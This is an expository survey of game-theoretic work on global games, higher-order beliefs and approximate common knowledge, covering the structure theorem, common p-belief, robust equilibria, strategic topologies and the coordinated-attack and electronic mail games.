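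When y = 0.4, σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, there are now three equilibria in which players invest if their combined estimate of θ is above a cutoff. The cutoffs are almost 0, about 0.39 and almost 1. Players who put θ at about 0.4 invest in the equilibrium with the lowest cutoff and stay out in the one with the highest. So both outcomes that are possible under common knowledge are possible again, even though θ is still not common knowledge.

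The published estimate stops the elimination by changing what each player believes about the other's estimate. Suppose Ann's combined estimate is 0.35. The published figure is 0.4 and fairly accurate, so she concludes that her private signal was probably too low and that Bob's was probably higher. She is about 97% sure that his combined estimate is higher than hers. If he invests whenever his estimate is higher than hers, investing gives her about 0.35 − 0.03 = 0.32. With private signals alone, she would have thought it only 50% likely that his estimate was higher, and the elimination that starts with estimates below 0 would have ruled out investing at hers too.

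Even when there is only one equilibrium, public news affects behaviour more than its accuracy alone would justify. With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, Ann is indifferent between investing and staying out when the published estimate and her own are both 1/2. If the published estimate falls by 0.01, her private signal would have to be 0.0025 higher to restore her estimate of θ, but almost 0.04 higher to make her willing to invest again, because she also has to allow for the effect of the bad news on Bob. Morris and Shin call the ratio between these two amounts, here about 15, the publicity multiplier.

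They suggest that this may be why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements that contain little news. They also cite Michael Chwe's 1998 study of Super Bowl advertising, which has an unusually high price per viewer. Chwe found that the advertisers who paid this premium sold goods that people want more if others buy them too, such as the Apple Macintosh or beer, rather than goods like batteries. This is indirect evidence, since an advertiser may have other reasons to want a large audience.

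A market price reflects many traders' private information, and everyone can see it, so better private information may produce a better public signal. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007), Morris and Shin acknowledge that several economists have used this mechanism to restore multiple equilibria. They also discuss Christopher Sims's complaint that debates about the relative accuracy of signals have no clear meaning if nobody can say what the signals are in real life.

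They reply that the argument for a single outcome doesn't need noisy signals. It works if a player's own view of the investment doesn't affect her beliefs about where she ranks among the players in optimism. A student who knows only her own exam score similarly has to judge whether the exam was easy for everyone or she did unusually well. If players reason like a student who always takes a high score as a sign that she ranks highly, the condition fails and there may be several equilibria. Public information tends to have this effect, because it gives players a common standard for judging whether their own information is unusual.

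### Larger games and hidden defenders

Van Damme and Carlsson's theorem says that with two players and two actions, small errors leave only one outcome, which does not depend on how the errors are distributed. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner show in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that small errors also leave only one outcome with any number of players and actions, provided that higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the others. In these larger games, however, the outcome may depend on fine details of the errors. Morris and Shin mention examples with only three players and two actions, or two players and four actions.

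In one practical case, many small traders and one large trader decide whether to attack a currency peg. The outcome depends on whether the large trader's information is better or worse than the small traders', even when everyone's errors are tiny.

Currency attacks and bank runs became two of the main applications of global games, and political scientists have used related ideas to study coups. A speculator gains by attacking a peg only if enough others attack as well. With common knowledge of the state of the economy, there may be one equilibrium with an attack and one without, so the theory cannot predict the effect of a policy. It can when there is only one equilibrium, and Yildiz shows in his lecture slides *Global Games* (2024) that higher transaction costs then make an attack less likely and a more overvalued peg makes one more likely.

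These predictions require each trader's incentive to attack to move steadily in one direction as her signal changes. Lukyanov and Yosifov (2026), in *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection*, break this pattern by adding a large investor who can secretly pay to defend the peg. The investor defends only when the economy seems moderately strong, because a defence is hopeless when the economy is very weak and unnecessary when it is strong. For one set of parameters, they prove with computer arithmetic that there are exactly three equilibria in which small traders follow a common cutoff. The investor sometimes defends the peg in two of them and never does in the third. The model has no public signal, and the traders' errors are of a fixed size. The example therefore limits the general argument for uniqueness but does not contradict van Damme and Carlsson's theorem, which is about vanishing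 errors.

### The structure theorem

At θ = 0.4, private errors always lead the players to stay out. Whether nearly ideal players stay out in general depends on the kind of error, so this result doesn't show that players would invest only in the ideal case.

Suppose the published estimate is y = 1, with τ = 0.1, and the private signals are much more accurate, with σ = 0.014. They are accurate enough that there is only one equilibrium, in which players invest if their combined estimate is above about 0.22. If Ann's private signal is 0.4, she gives the published estimate little weight and estimates θ at 0.41. The published estimate still raises her expectation of Bob's signal slightly above her own, and because both private signals are so accurate, this small difference makes her 72% sure that his signal is higher than hers. If he invests at all such signals, investing gives her an expected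 payoff of about 0.41 − 0.28 = 0.13.

If both errors shrink, with σ proportional to τ², the cutoff stays at about 0.22. The players always invest, and their beliefs at every order approach those they would have if it were common knowledge that θ is 0.4. With private errors alone, their beliefs approach the same limit, but they always stay out.

Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), use a version of this example to introduce a much more general result. Two types count as close if their beliefs are almost the same up to some large order k, however much they differ at higher orders. According to the structure theorem, if an action is rationalizable for a type in a model with finitely many types, then there are types arbitrarily close to that type for which the action is the only rationalizable one.

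The theorem relies on a richness assumption that for each action of each player, some possible value of θ makes that action strictly better than the player's other actions, whatever the other players do. The investment game meets this assumption if the possible values of θ include both 1.2, which makes investing dominant, and −0.4, which makes staying out dominant. These values need to be possible only in a weak sense, since the players can all be certain that θ is 0.4, certain that the others are certain, and so on for a million levels.

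We can see how the proof works by building such types at θ = 0.4:

- Type 0 is certain that θ is 1.2, and therefore invests.
- Type 1 is certain that θ is 0.4 and that the other player is type 0. She expects him to invest, so investing is worth 0.4 to her, and she invests too.
- Type 2 is certain that θ is 0.4 and that the other player is type 1, so she also invests, and so on.

Type 100 has the same beliefs as an ideal player for the first hundred orders, but investing is her only rationalizable action. If type 0 is instead certain that θ is −0.4, he stays out. Type 1 then expects to be alone if she invests, so she stays out, and so does every later type. As in the level-k model, type 0's action determines what all the later types do.

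Weinstein and Yildiz show that the result also holds for players who start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since, so it does not require types that are wrong about each other. They illustrate this with two electronic mail games in which each message has a one-half chance of getting lost. In both, θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or some other value, and Ann's computer starts the exchange when θ is 0.4. The players stay out after any number of messages if the other value is −0.4, but always invest if it is 1.2.

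In the second game, Ann invests if θ is 1.2. If Bob hears nothing, he is two-thirds sure that θ is 1.2, so he invests. If Ann knows that θ is 0.4 but gets no reply, she is two-thirds sure that Bob heard nothing and will invest, so investing is worth at least 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.07, to her. The same calculation applies at every later step. After twenty messages, the players have high-order mutual knowledge that θ is 0.4, but their behaviour still depends on what other value θ could have had at the start.

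So how players behave just short of the limit depends on which series we choose, just as the length of a path near the diagonal of a square depends on whether we choose staircases or bent paths.

The theorem also limits how far game theorists can narrow down the set of reasonable outcomes. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that the only predictions that hold for all types close to the ideal one are those that hold for every rationalizable action. At θ = 0.4, investing and staying out are both rationalizable, so no prediction about which one a player will choose holds for all nearby types. That includes predicting that Ann and Bob will invest because it is better for both, or that they will stay out because it is risk-dominant.

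Yet types with more than one rationalizable action are exceptional in a topological sense. Given richness, the types with only one rationalizable action form an open and dense set. An arbitrarily small change in beliefs can turn any type into one of these, and a small enough further change will not alter its action. An economist who measured Ann's beliefs up to the hundredth order could therefore never rule out that she has only one rationalizable action, but might be unable to tell which one. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that this does not mean few types have several rationalizable actions, since "dense" describes closeness, not probability.

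They also restrict the result to what players believe once they have their information, and leave out how likely those beliefs were to arise. In the example with y = 1, the published estimate is six standard deviations away from θ, which would almost never happen. In the mail games, long exchanges are rare because half of all messages get lost. Suppose an economist thinks it equally likely that θ = 0.4 is common knowledge, that the players are in the first mail game, or that they are in the second. If she then finds that Ann knows that θ = 0.4 to twenty orders, the economist should think common knowledge more likely than a long exchange by odds of about a million to one, and could reasonably rely on the ideal model. The theorem is therefore most troubling where nobody has good grounds for assigning such probabilities.

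### Weaker assumptions about payoffs

Richness is also a strong assumption. It amounts to giving up all common knowledge about payoffs, which Penta (2013) argues is an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. People may not know exactly what an investment is worth but still agree that some values are impossible.

Richness fails in the joint venture because putting money in is never dominant. Whether the venture is sound or a fraud, a player who puts money in loses 2 if the other stays out. Staying out is dominant if the venture is a fraud, so a remote suspicion of fraud can make it the only reasonable action, as in the electronic mail game. But no pattern of beliefs can make putting money in the only reasonable action, because if each player expects the other to stay out, both do better by staying out, whatever they believe about the venture.

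Penta replaces richness with a condition that we can check for any set of possible payoffs. He identifies the actions that are uniquely rationalizable for some beliefs. If an action is in this set, and a player can justify it by expecting the others to choose actions from their own sets, then it is the only rationalizable action for some type arbitrarily close to hers. In the joint venture, the set contains staying out but not putting money in. Penta's earlier paper, *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information* (2012), allows players to have some reliable information about payoffs and covers games with one move or several.

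In games with several moves, a strategy includes plans for situations that may never arise, and no payoffs can make such a plan strictly better than the alternatives if play never reaches that situation. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, drops the richness assumption for these games and shows that the structure theorem holds exactly when every strategy that is rationalizable for some type is the only rationalizable strategy for some type with the same information about payoffs. A weaker condition is enough to make the types with a single rationalizable strategy open and dense: each set of rationalizable strategies must contain at least one strategy that is uniquely rationalizable in this way. A condition of this weaker kind holds in the joint venture, even though the structure theorem fails there.

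Wang's results are more encouraging for economists who are willing to keep assuming some common knowledge. In one application, the players doubt only whether a piece of private information is private, and allowing for this doubt can sometimes narrow the predictions without making them fragile. Wang also cites Heifetz and Kets, who get a similar benefit by allowing for doubts about how well the other players reason.

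### When high orders hardly matter

In some games a mistake about the hundredth order of belief makes almost no difference. Suppose Ann and Bob each own a firm that makes the same product at no cost, and each chooses how much to supply, between 0 and 1. The price is θ minus their total supply. If Ann expects Bob to supply some amount, her best reply is half of what she expects θ to be, minus half of what she expects Bob to supply. Bob reasons in the same way, so we can replace Ann's expectation of his supply with her expectation of his calculation, and repeat this as often as we like:

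$$q_A=\frac{E_A[\theta]}{2}-\frac{E_AE_B[\theta]}{4}+\frac{E_AE_BE_A[\theta]}{8}-\cdots$$

Here $E_A[\theta]$ is what Ann expects θ to be, and $E_AE_B[\theta]$ is what she expects Bob to expect. Each order of belief counts half as much as the one before. If θ = 0.9 is common knowledge, the series adds up to 0.3. If Ann's expectations match this case for the first ten orders, her supply differs from 0.3 by at most 1/1024, whatever her higher-order expectations are. In this example, almost common knowledge therefore leads to nearly the same supply as common knowledge.

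Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2007), extend this example to a large class of games. Their condition, global stability, is that when a player's beliefs about the others' actions change, her best reply changes by at most a fraction b of that amount, with b below 1. In the supply game b is 1/2. If two types agree on their first k orders of belief, their equilibrium actions differ by at most b^k times the largest possible difference between equilibrium actions. If this largest difference is 1, the bound guarantees predictions to within 0.01 after seven orders when b is 1/2, but only after 44 when b is 0.9. Weinstein and Yildiz caution that the number of orders needed may be too high to be useful in practice.

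If a player's best reply changes by more than their belief about the other's action, high-order expectations can matter more than low-order ones. Weinstein and Yildiz consider players who each want to choose θ plus b times the other's action. The expectation at order k then has weight b^(k−1), so with b = 1.5 the tenth order counts about 38 times as much as the first. A model that is wrong only about the high orders may therefore predict badly.

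Public information can still have an outsized effect in stable games. Levin describes a game in which each person wants to choose a number close to θ but also close to the average of everyone's choices, with weight r on the second aim. If the private and public signals are equally accurate, the best estimate of θ gives each a weight of one half. But if r is 0.8, people give the public signal a weight of 5/6, because it is also a better guide to what others will choose. With r still at 0.8, slightly improving the public signal makes people's choices less accurate overall if its precision (one divided by the variance of its error) is less than 12% of a private signal's precision.

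Global stability does not conflict with the structure theorem. When best replies are unique, global stability leaves each type with only one rationalizable action, so there is no other rationalizable action that small doubts could lead a player to take. The investment game is not globally stable. At θ = 0.4, Ann's best reply jumps from staying out to investing as her confidence that Bob will invest passes 60%, whereas global stability requires her action to change by only a fraction of the change in her belief. In *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz study games in which players choose from a continuous range and have a single best reply to any belief. Even without the richness assumption, they can identify which actions are possible in equilibrium for a player whose lower-order beliefs we know, so an economist can check how much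 a particular model depends on the higher-order beliefs that nobody can observe.

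## Which kind of closeness preserves behaviour

Each message that Ann's and Bob's computers exchange adds an order of mutual knowledge, but brings the players no closer to choosing B. The number of orders is therefore a poor measure of how close they are to common knowledge if the aim is to predict whether they can coordinate. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposed a different measure, which keeps all the infinitely many orders but requires only belief with high probability at each one, instead of knowledge.

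Whether players with "nearly common knowledge" act like ideal players depends on which of two senses is meant. They can act almost exactly like ideal players if they have approximate common knowledge in Monderer and Samet's sense, but may act nothing like them if they have almost common knowledge in Rubinstein's sense, meaning knowledge of many orders but not all.

### Common p-belief

A person p-believes a fact if she gives it a probability of at least p. $B^p(E)$ denotes the set of possible worlds in which everyone p-believes the fact E. E is common p-belief in the worlds that belong to

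$$C^p(E)=B^p(E)\cap B^p(B^p(E))\cap B^p(B^p(B^p(E)))\cap\cdots$$

In these worlds everyone is at least p sure of E, everyone is at least p sure that everyone is at least p sure of E, and so on without end. If p is 1, this is common knowledge, apart from possibilities that have probability zero.

Common p-belief has an equivalent definition that doesn't require checking infinitely many levels. An event F is p-evident if everyone gives it a probability of at least p whenever it happens, or $F\subseteq B^p(F)$ in symbols. Monderer and Samet proved that E is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event F has happened and everyone p-believes E whenever F happens.

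Such an event is enough because it guarantees every level of belief. When F happens, everyone p-believes E, which is the first level. Everyone is also at least p sure that F has happened, and so at least p sure that everyone p-believes E, which is the second level. Since F guarantees the second level too, the same step gives the third, and so on. The public events that Lewis used to explain common knowledge work in the same way, with p equal to 1.

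### Why strict equilibria survive

An equilibrium is strict if each player would do worse by changing her action. Both choosing B is a strict equilibrium when the venture is sound. Each player needs to be only two-thirds sure that the other will choose B, so B can still be her best choice if she has some doubt.

Suppose each player chooses B when at least two-thirds sure that the venture's soundness is common 2/3-belief, and A otherwise. Whenever it is common 2/3-belief, both players are at least this sure, so both choose B. Each is then at least two-thirds sure that the venture is sound and that the other is choosing B, which makes B a best reply. A player who is less sure does better with A. The two strategies are therefore an equilibrium, even though neither player may know that the other will choose B.

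Monderer and Samet's theorem extends this argument to every strict equilibrium of a game with finitely many actions. If p is close to 1 and, with probability close to 1, the players have common p-belief that the payoffs are those of the ideal game, then there is an equilibrium in which they act as they do in the ideal game almost all the time. The short proof in Oyama's lecture notes, *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (2015), fixes the players' behaviour wherever the common belief holds and lets them do whatever is best elsewhere. The theorem holds even if the players start from different probabilities.

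The theorem guarantees only that the equilibrium exists. Both choosing A is still an equilibrium too, as it is for ideal players.

### Both versions of the mail game

With endless confirmations and a 1/10 chance of losing each message, Bob is certain that the first message has arrived whenever it has, but Ann is only 9/19 sure (about 47%) if she hears nothing back. The first message's arrival is therefore 9/19-evident. When it arrives, both players know that the venture is sound, so the soundness is common 9/19-belief, well below the 2/3 required for B.

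Further messages don't raise this figure. Once one message has arrived, both players are at least two-thirds sure of the venture. For both to be at least two-thirds sure that they share this confidence, a second message must arrive, because Ann is only 47% sure of it until then. Each further level requires another message, so however many messages arrive, the players reach only finitely many levels.

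If the probability of loss is ε, the highest p for which the venture's soundness can be common p-belief is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε). Better computers bring this limit closer to 1/2, but it stays below 1/2. As Morris and Shin show, the venture's soundness is therefore never common p-belief when p is 1/2 or more.

When Ann's computer sends a single message and Bob's never replies, Ann stays 90% sure that the message arrived. The message's arrival is 0.9-evident, so it is common 0.9-belief that the venture is sound, and both players can choose B. The same reasoning applies to the other exchanges that restored coordination.

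| Exchange, with ε = 1/10 | Orders of mutual knowledge | Highest p for common p-belief | Can both choose B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message, which arrives | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| A mediator's message to each player, both of which arrive | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Confirmations that stop after ten messages, all of which arrive | 10 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Endless confirmations, of which a million arrive | 1,000,000 | 0.47 | No |

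Players can therefore have more orders of knowledge but weaker common belief. The third row also shows why the theorem requires common belief to be likely as well as strong. All ten messages arrive only 35% of the time, and if any is lost, the players do not reach common 2/3-belief.

### When better information hurts

Suppose the chance of a fraud is only 1/10, and the players can neither read the accounts nor communicate. Each is 90% sure that the venture is sound, and each knows that the other is equally sure. It is then common 0.9-belief that the venture is sound. If both choose B, each gets 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average.

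In a variant of this example, Ann reads the accounts and the computers exchange endless confirmations, with ε = 1/10. If Bob hears nothing, he assigns a fraud probability 10/19 and chooses A. By the usual induction, neither player ever chooses B. Both are better informed than before, but each now gets 0 instead of 0.7. Morris uses an example with this structure to show that better information can reduce common p-belief.

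Morris also warns against iterated p-belief, a condition that sounds almost the same as common p-belief. It holds, for example, if Ann is 99% sure of a fact, 99% sure that Bob is 99% sure of it, 99% sure that Bob is 99% sure that she is 99% sure of it, and so on, and the same is true of Bob. Each step concerns one person's belief, whereas common p-belief requires each player to be confident that both players believe the fact at once. The distinction doesn't matter for knowledge, because someone who knows two things also knows that both are true. But someone can be 60% sure of each of two things and much less sure that both are true.

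The gap can change what players do. Morris considers a game in which each player gets 9 if both act, loses 10 if they act alone, and gets 0 if they don't act. A player needs to be a little more than 52% confident that the other will act before acting is worthwhile. For any p below 1, Morris constructs a case in which the payoffs are very likely to be iterated p-belief, yet neither player ever acts. These cases are extremely contrived. To combine iterated 0.999-belief with a lack of common 0.501-belief, Morris's construction uses about 5 × 10^13213 possible worlds, although the minimum needed may be far lower. Iterated p-belief is more useful for determining whether players who keep adjusting to each other's past behaviour will go on choosing an action.

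### Equilibria that survive every small doubt

Applying Monderer and Samet's theorem requires knowing something about beliefs at every order, which is rarely possible. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, start with a simpler quantity, the probability that the payoffs differ from those of the model. They call an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are almost always those of the model has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. The payoffs in the remaining cases can be anything, and the players' information can take any form, including an endless exchange of confirmations.

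One test for robustness uses p-dominance. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever she believes with probability at least p that the others will follow the equilibrium. The threshold p can differ between players, and if the thresholds add up to less than 1, the equilibrium is robust.

In the A/B game, A is a best reply for anyone who is at least one-third sure that the other player will choose A. The two thresholds add up to 2/3, so the equilibrium where both choose A is robust. The thresholds for B add up to 4/3, so B fails this test. Failing doesn't always mean that an equilibrium is fragile, but it does here. Kajii and Morris prove that if a two-player, two-action game has two strict equilibria, only the risk-dominant one is robust, leaving aside ties. This agrees with van Damme and Carlsson's result for small observation errors, but covers a different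 and in some ways much wider range of doubts.

The test works because a very likely event must also be common p-belief most of the time if p is low enough. Suppose the payoffs are those of the A/B game in all but 1% of cases, and take p = 1/3. Among the cases where Ann is less than one-third sure that the payoffs are the usual ones, usual payoffs are less than half as common as unusual ones. So the original 1% can make her doubtful in at most another 0.5% of cases. Those cases can make Bob doubtful about Ann in at most another 0.25%, and so on. The usual payoffs therefore fail to be common 1/3-belief in at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ⋯ = 2% of cases.

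Kajii and Morris (1995), the working paper of the same title, contains the general calculation. If two players share the same initial probabilities, an event of probability 1 − δ that concerns only what they each know is common p-belief with a probability of at least

$$1-\delta\,\frac{1-p}{1-2p}\qquad\text{for } p<\tfrac12 .$$

With δ = 0.01 and p = 1/3, this is 0.98, so there is an equilibrium in which both players choose A at least 98% of the time, however information travels between them. The guarantee weakens as p rises, because the fraction multiplying δ grows from 2 at p = 1/3 to 3 at p = 0.4 and 25.5 at p = 0.49. For p of 1/2 or more there is no guarantee, because each round of doubt can be as large as the last or larger. An event can then have any probability below 1 and still never be common p-belief.

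This also limits how much the structure theorem matters in practice. According to the theorem, each action is the only reasonable choice under some beliefs arbitrarily close to the ideal ones. In the investment game with θ = 0.4, staying out is a best reply for anyone who is at least 40% sure that the other player will stay out. If the players share a prior and, in 99% of cases, both know that θ is 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which they both stay out at least 97% of the time. The beliefs that would force a player to invest can therefore arise in at most 3% of cases.

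Some games have no robust equilibrium. In one of Kajii and Morris's examples, three players sit in a circle and each chooses Heads, Tails or Safe. Safe always gives 1/4. A player who chooses Heads or Tails gets 1 if the player on her left chose the opposite side, −1 if he chose the same side, and 0 if he chose Safe. When the payoffs are common knowledge, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose Safe, and it is strict.

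Suppose that in some very rare situation one player has a reason to choose Heads whatever the others do. The player on his right cannot always tell whether this situation has arisen, but when it might have, she is at least two-thirds sure that he is choosing Heads. Tails is then worth at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to her, which is better than Safe. This gives the next player a reason to choose Heads, and so on around the circle, through every possible state of the players' information. Nobody ever chooses Safe, however rare the original situation is, so a prediction based on the game's single equilibrium would be wrong about every choice. The players average about 1/3 each instead of 1/4.

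If a game's equilibrium remains the only one when players can also base their choices on private signals that may be related to each other, it still predicts behaviour well when players have small doubts about the game. Ordinary matching pennies, in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other doesn't, meets this condition. Kajii and Morris show that a small doubt can make each player's choice perfectly predictable to anyone who knows that player's information, but each of the four combinations of heads and tails still occurs about a quarter of the time, as in the ideal case.

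Two restrictions on the players' information would make every strict equilibrium robust, including the one where both choose B. The first is an upper limit on the number of possible states, which forces the chain of doubt to end. Kajii and Morris don't find this very reassuring, because a large number of states allows a long chain, and a doubt that seems small may still be big enough to spread along all of it. The second is independence, which means that Ann can't infer anything about what Bob has learned from what she has learned. That would be a strange assumption about two people looking into the same venture.

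The test is harder to pass in larger groups, because the players' thresholds must still add up to less than 1. If ten players have the same threshold, each must be willing to follow the equilibrium when she is less than 10% sure that the other nine will.

### What counts as close

A topology is a mathematical way of specifying which things are close to each other. A topology on situations determines which sequences of situations approach a given limit, and therefore whether behaviour jumps at that limit. More sequences approach the limit under a coarse topology than under a fine one.

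If we compare players' beliefs one order at a time, longer and longer mail exchanges approach common knowledge, but behaviour jumps at the limit. This topology is therefore too coarse to predict what players do. If we instead treated no situation as close to any other, behaviour would never jump, but we could learn nothing about real players from ideal ones. The most useful topology is the coarsest one without jumps, because it lets us apply the ideal case as widely as we safely can.

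Keeping each player's own information nearly the same is not enough to preserve behaviour. Monderer and Samet (1996) show this with an example in *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information*. Chance draws a whole number, positive or negative, and each number is 4/5 as likely as its neighbour on the side nearer to zero. Two players then each choose Odd, Even or Cooperate. Correctly guessing whether the number is odd or even pays 6, and a wrong guess pays 0. Cooperating pays 4 if the other player also cooperates and 0 otherwise.

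The first player learns only which pair the number is in, such as 38 and 39 or 40 and 41. The second player's pairs overlap with these, such as 39 and 40. A guess is right at most 5/9 of the time and is worth at most 3.33, so there is an equilibrium in which both players always cooperate and get 4.

Now suppose the first player can tell 40 from 41, which makes a difference about once in 38,000 draws. When she sees 40, she chooses Even and gets 6 for certain. If the second player learns that the number is 39 or 40, he gives 40 a probability of 4/9, so his expected payoff from cooperating is at most 4 × 5/9 = 2.22, and he guesses too. The first player then has the same reason to guess when she learns that the number is 38 or 39, and the guessing spreads in both directions until nobody cooperates at any number. Monderer and Samet calculate that even players who ignore gains below 0.1 would cooperate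 at most 4% of the time.

They conclude that two situations are close only if the players have a strong common belief that everyone's information is nearly the same in both. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (Bergemann, Morris and Veiel, 2024) applies this idea to beliefs of every order. An information structure gives the probabilities of the possible payoffs, together with the players' beliefs and higher-order beliefs about them. Roughly, two structures are within distance d of each other if, under each structure, with probability at least 1 − d, the players have common (1 − d)-belief that their beliefs are within d of beliefs that can occur under both.

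Bergemann and colleagues prove that the topology based on this distance is the coarsest one that keeps equilibrium outcomes continuous. It correctly separates the two versions of the mail game. As ε shrinks, the exchange with one message approaches the case in which both players know whether the venture is sound and this is common knowledge. The exchange with endless confirmations doesn't. (Bergemann and colleagues use both "almost" and "approximate" in their names for the topology, but it has to do with common p-belief and not with Rubinstein's almost common knowledge.)

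The first of the proof's two parts shows that close structures lead to similar outcomes. We take an equilibrium under one structure and have the players under the other act in much the same way wherever the strong common belief holds. Each player is nearly certain that the others are acting this way, and so loses very little by doing the same. In the few remaining cases, players can do whatever suits them, because those cases hardly affect the overall outcome.

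The second part shows that no coarser topology would work. If two structures are not close, we can design a game whose outcomes differ between them. In one half, players earn the most by truthfully reporting their beliefs up to some high order. In the other half, they choose between two actions, and one action is dominant for any player whose reported beliefs could only come from the first structure. Other players also prefer this action if they see even a small chance that somebody else is taking it. The action therefore spreads under the first structure, as A does in the mail game, but under the second nobody has to take it.

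The topology reduces to ordinary closeness of probabilities if there is only one player, if the players' information is independent, or if we fix a finite list of possible beliefs. These are much the same conditions under which Kajii and Morris found that strict equilibria are safe. Bergemann and colleagues also show that every information structure has others arbitrarily close to it with finitely many types, no two of which have the same beliefs about the payoffs. Someone deciding what to tell the players can therefore concentrate on these simple structures.

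Earlier economists had found two topologies of this kind, and for decades nobody knew whether they agreed. Monderer and Samet varied what each player could distinguish and kept the probabilities fixed, while a 1998 article by Kajii and Morris varied the probabilities and kept the players' possible types fixed. Comparing the two topologies requires deciding which types in one situation correspond to which types in another. For example, an investor who learns whether a share price is above or below $5 has two types, and so does one who learns whether it is above or below $5.02. The natural match for "below $5" is "below $5.02".

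Kajii and Morris conjectured that the two topologies agree once we match the types suitably, and Kambhampati (2025) proved it in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge*. Under this matching, a distance of at most d in Monderer and Samet's sense implies a distance of at most d in the other. In the reverse direction, the distance can grow by a factor of at most the number of players plus one. Results proved with one description of information therefore carry over to the other.

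All these continuity results allow players to pass up very small gains. Kambhampati notes that if players must do exactly what is best, the only topology that preserves behaviour in all games is the useless one in which no two situations are close.

### Conventions with many options

Small gains matter most when players choose from a continuous range of actions. In an example from Morris and Shin, the two generals have retired and meet every weekend on a long street. They prefer the bar at one end, point 0, in dry weather and the restaurant at the other end, point 1, in wet weather, but each cares most about being close to the other. One general lives there and sees the weather, while the other visits and relies on a forecast that is wrong with probability ε. The weather is therefore common (1 − ε)-belief.

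In an exact equilibrium, the two generals cannot use this information and must go to the same place in all weather, no matter how good the forecast is. The local general wants to stand at the average of the places where the visitor might be. If the visitor's wet and dry spots are a distance D apart, the local general's best spots are only (1 − 2ε)D apart, because the forecast may be wrong. The visitor's best spots are in turn closer together than the local general's by the same factor, so both distances must be zero.

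This is consistent with Monderer and Samet's theorem, which covers only games with finitely many actions. The failure is also fairly minor. Suppose the generals' convention is to go to 0 when they think it is dry and to 1 when they think it is wet. In Morris and Shin's payoffs, the local general could gain only ε² by moving a little towards the middle, which is 0.0001 if the forecast is wrong 1% of the time. The convention gives each general an average payoff almost 0.5 higher than any fixed meeting place would, so they would probably keep to it.

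### Reaching common belief in practice

How hard it is to reach common p-belief depends mainly on whether the players need a p above or below 1/2. Below 1/2, it is enough that the fact is very likely and the players start from the same probabilities. Morris and Shin describe a change in the payoffs that brings the threshold below 1/2. Suppose that when only one player chooses B, both players lose 2, instead of only the one who chose it. A then no longer protects a player from the other's mistake, and B becomes the best reply for anyone who is at least 40% sure that the other will choose it. If the chance of a fraud is 1%, there is an equilibrium in which both choose B at least 97% of the time, whatever system they use to communicate, even one with endless confirmations.

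Above 1/2, the players usually need some event that tends to reach everyone at once. A single message does this well for two people, but it is harder for larger groups. Suppose each of ten people reads a notice with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Someone who has read it is 95% sure that any one colleague has too, but only 63% sure that all nine have. If a project pays off only when all ten join, and each needs to be two-thirds sure of the rest, the notice isn't enough. Reading it aloud at a meeting would work much better, because the people there can see who else is listening.

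Private information rarely produces common p-belief with a high p. In the investment game, players near the cutoff who had only private signals were only about 50% sure that the other player would invest. They became more confident only when they also had a published estimate.

Uncertainty about timing can also hinder coordination. Morris and Shin consider two generals with no shared clock, whose messenger always arrives but is equally likely to take no time or one second. Each general gains 1 per second while both attack, and a general who attacks alone loses 2 per second. Suppose the second general plans to attack y seconds after receiving the message. Then y seconds after sending it, the first general thinks his colleague is equally likely to have begun attacking or to be still a second away. Attacking then would yield an expected 1/2 − 1 = −1/2 per second, so the first general waits until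 y + 1 seconds after sending the message. The second general is likewise unsure when the message was sent. If he expects the first general to attack x seconds after sending it, he waits until x seconds after receiving it, to be sure that the first general has begun.

So x must equal y + 1 and y must equal x. This is impossible, so in equilibrium the generals never attack, even if the delay is shortened to a thousandth of a second. If they could both be relied on to follow orders, they could attack as soon as they had the news, and neither would be alone for more than a thousandth of a second.

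## Doubt about the other players' rationality

Each step of the induction in the electronic mail game requires a further layer of certainty that both players are rational. The steps never end, so the full argument requires common certainty of rationality and players who can follow reasoning of any length. Real people meet neither requirement, and falling even slightly short can make B a sensible choice.

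### Three claims about the generals

Lederman presents the story of the two generals as a conflict between three claims:

- Rational generals attack only if they have common belief that they will both attack. (Common belief is like common knowledge, but with belief in place of knowledge.)
- Messages that may get lost cannot produce this common belief.
- It can be rational to attack after a small number of messages.

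Lederman rejects the view that attacking is never rational here. He argues that "rational" need only mean that an action makes sense, and that people often act together after exchanging a few messages that might not have arrived. A theory can plausibly imply that people are mistaken in a few odd laboratory games, but not in much of ordinary life.

Lederman imagines a northern general who has counted the messages carefully and knows exactly which levels of knowledge are missing. He has just received his fourth message, so the southern general must have received three. He thinks any sensible person would attack after three messages, so he should attack too. His reasoning seems perfectly good, although he admits that they have no common belief. So it seems we can't explain every reasonable attack by saying that the generals reach common belief after five or six messages, though some people may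 stop counting and act as if they had.

Lederman therefore rejects the claim that rational generals need common belief in the attack in order to attack. The proof of that claim starts by supposing that both generals attack. A rational general attacks only if he believes the other will, so both believe that both are attacking. If each also believes that the other is rational, he can conclude that the other believes this too, which gives a second level of belief. Each further level of belief in the attack requires a further level of belief in rationality. If the generals have mutual belief in their rationality only to order n, the proof guarantees mutual belief in the attack only to order n + 1. Lederman shows that for any finite n, such generals can rationally attack without common belief that they will.

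For example, suppose the generals have never met, and each fears that the other is a fanatic who would attack whatever the cost to his soldiers. They exchange notes that read "I will attack only if I believe that you will". After one note each way, each believes that the other is rational, and believes that the other believes this of him, but their confidence goes no further. In some versions of this story, the remaining suspicion of fanaticism allows them to attack together, which they could not do if their rationality were common belief.

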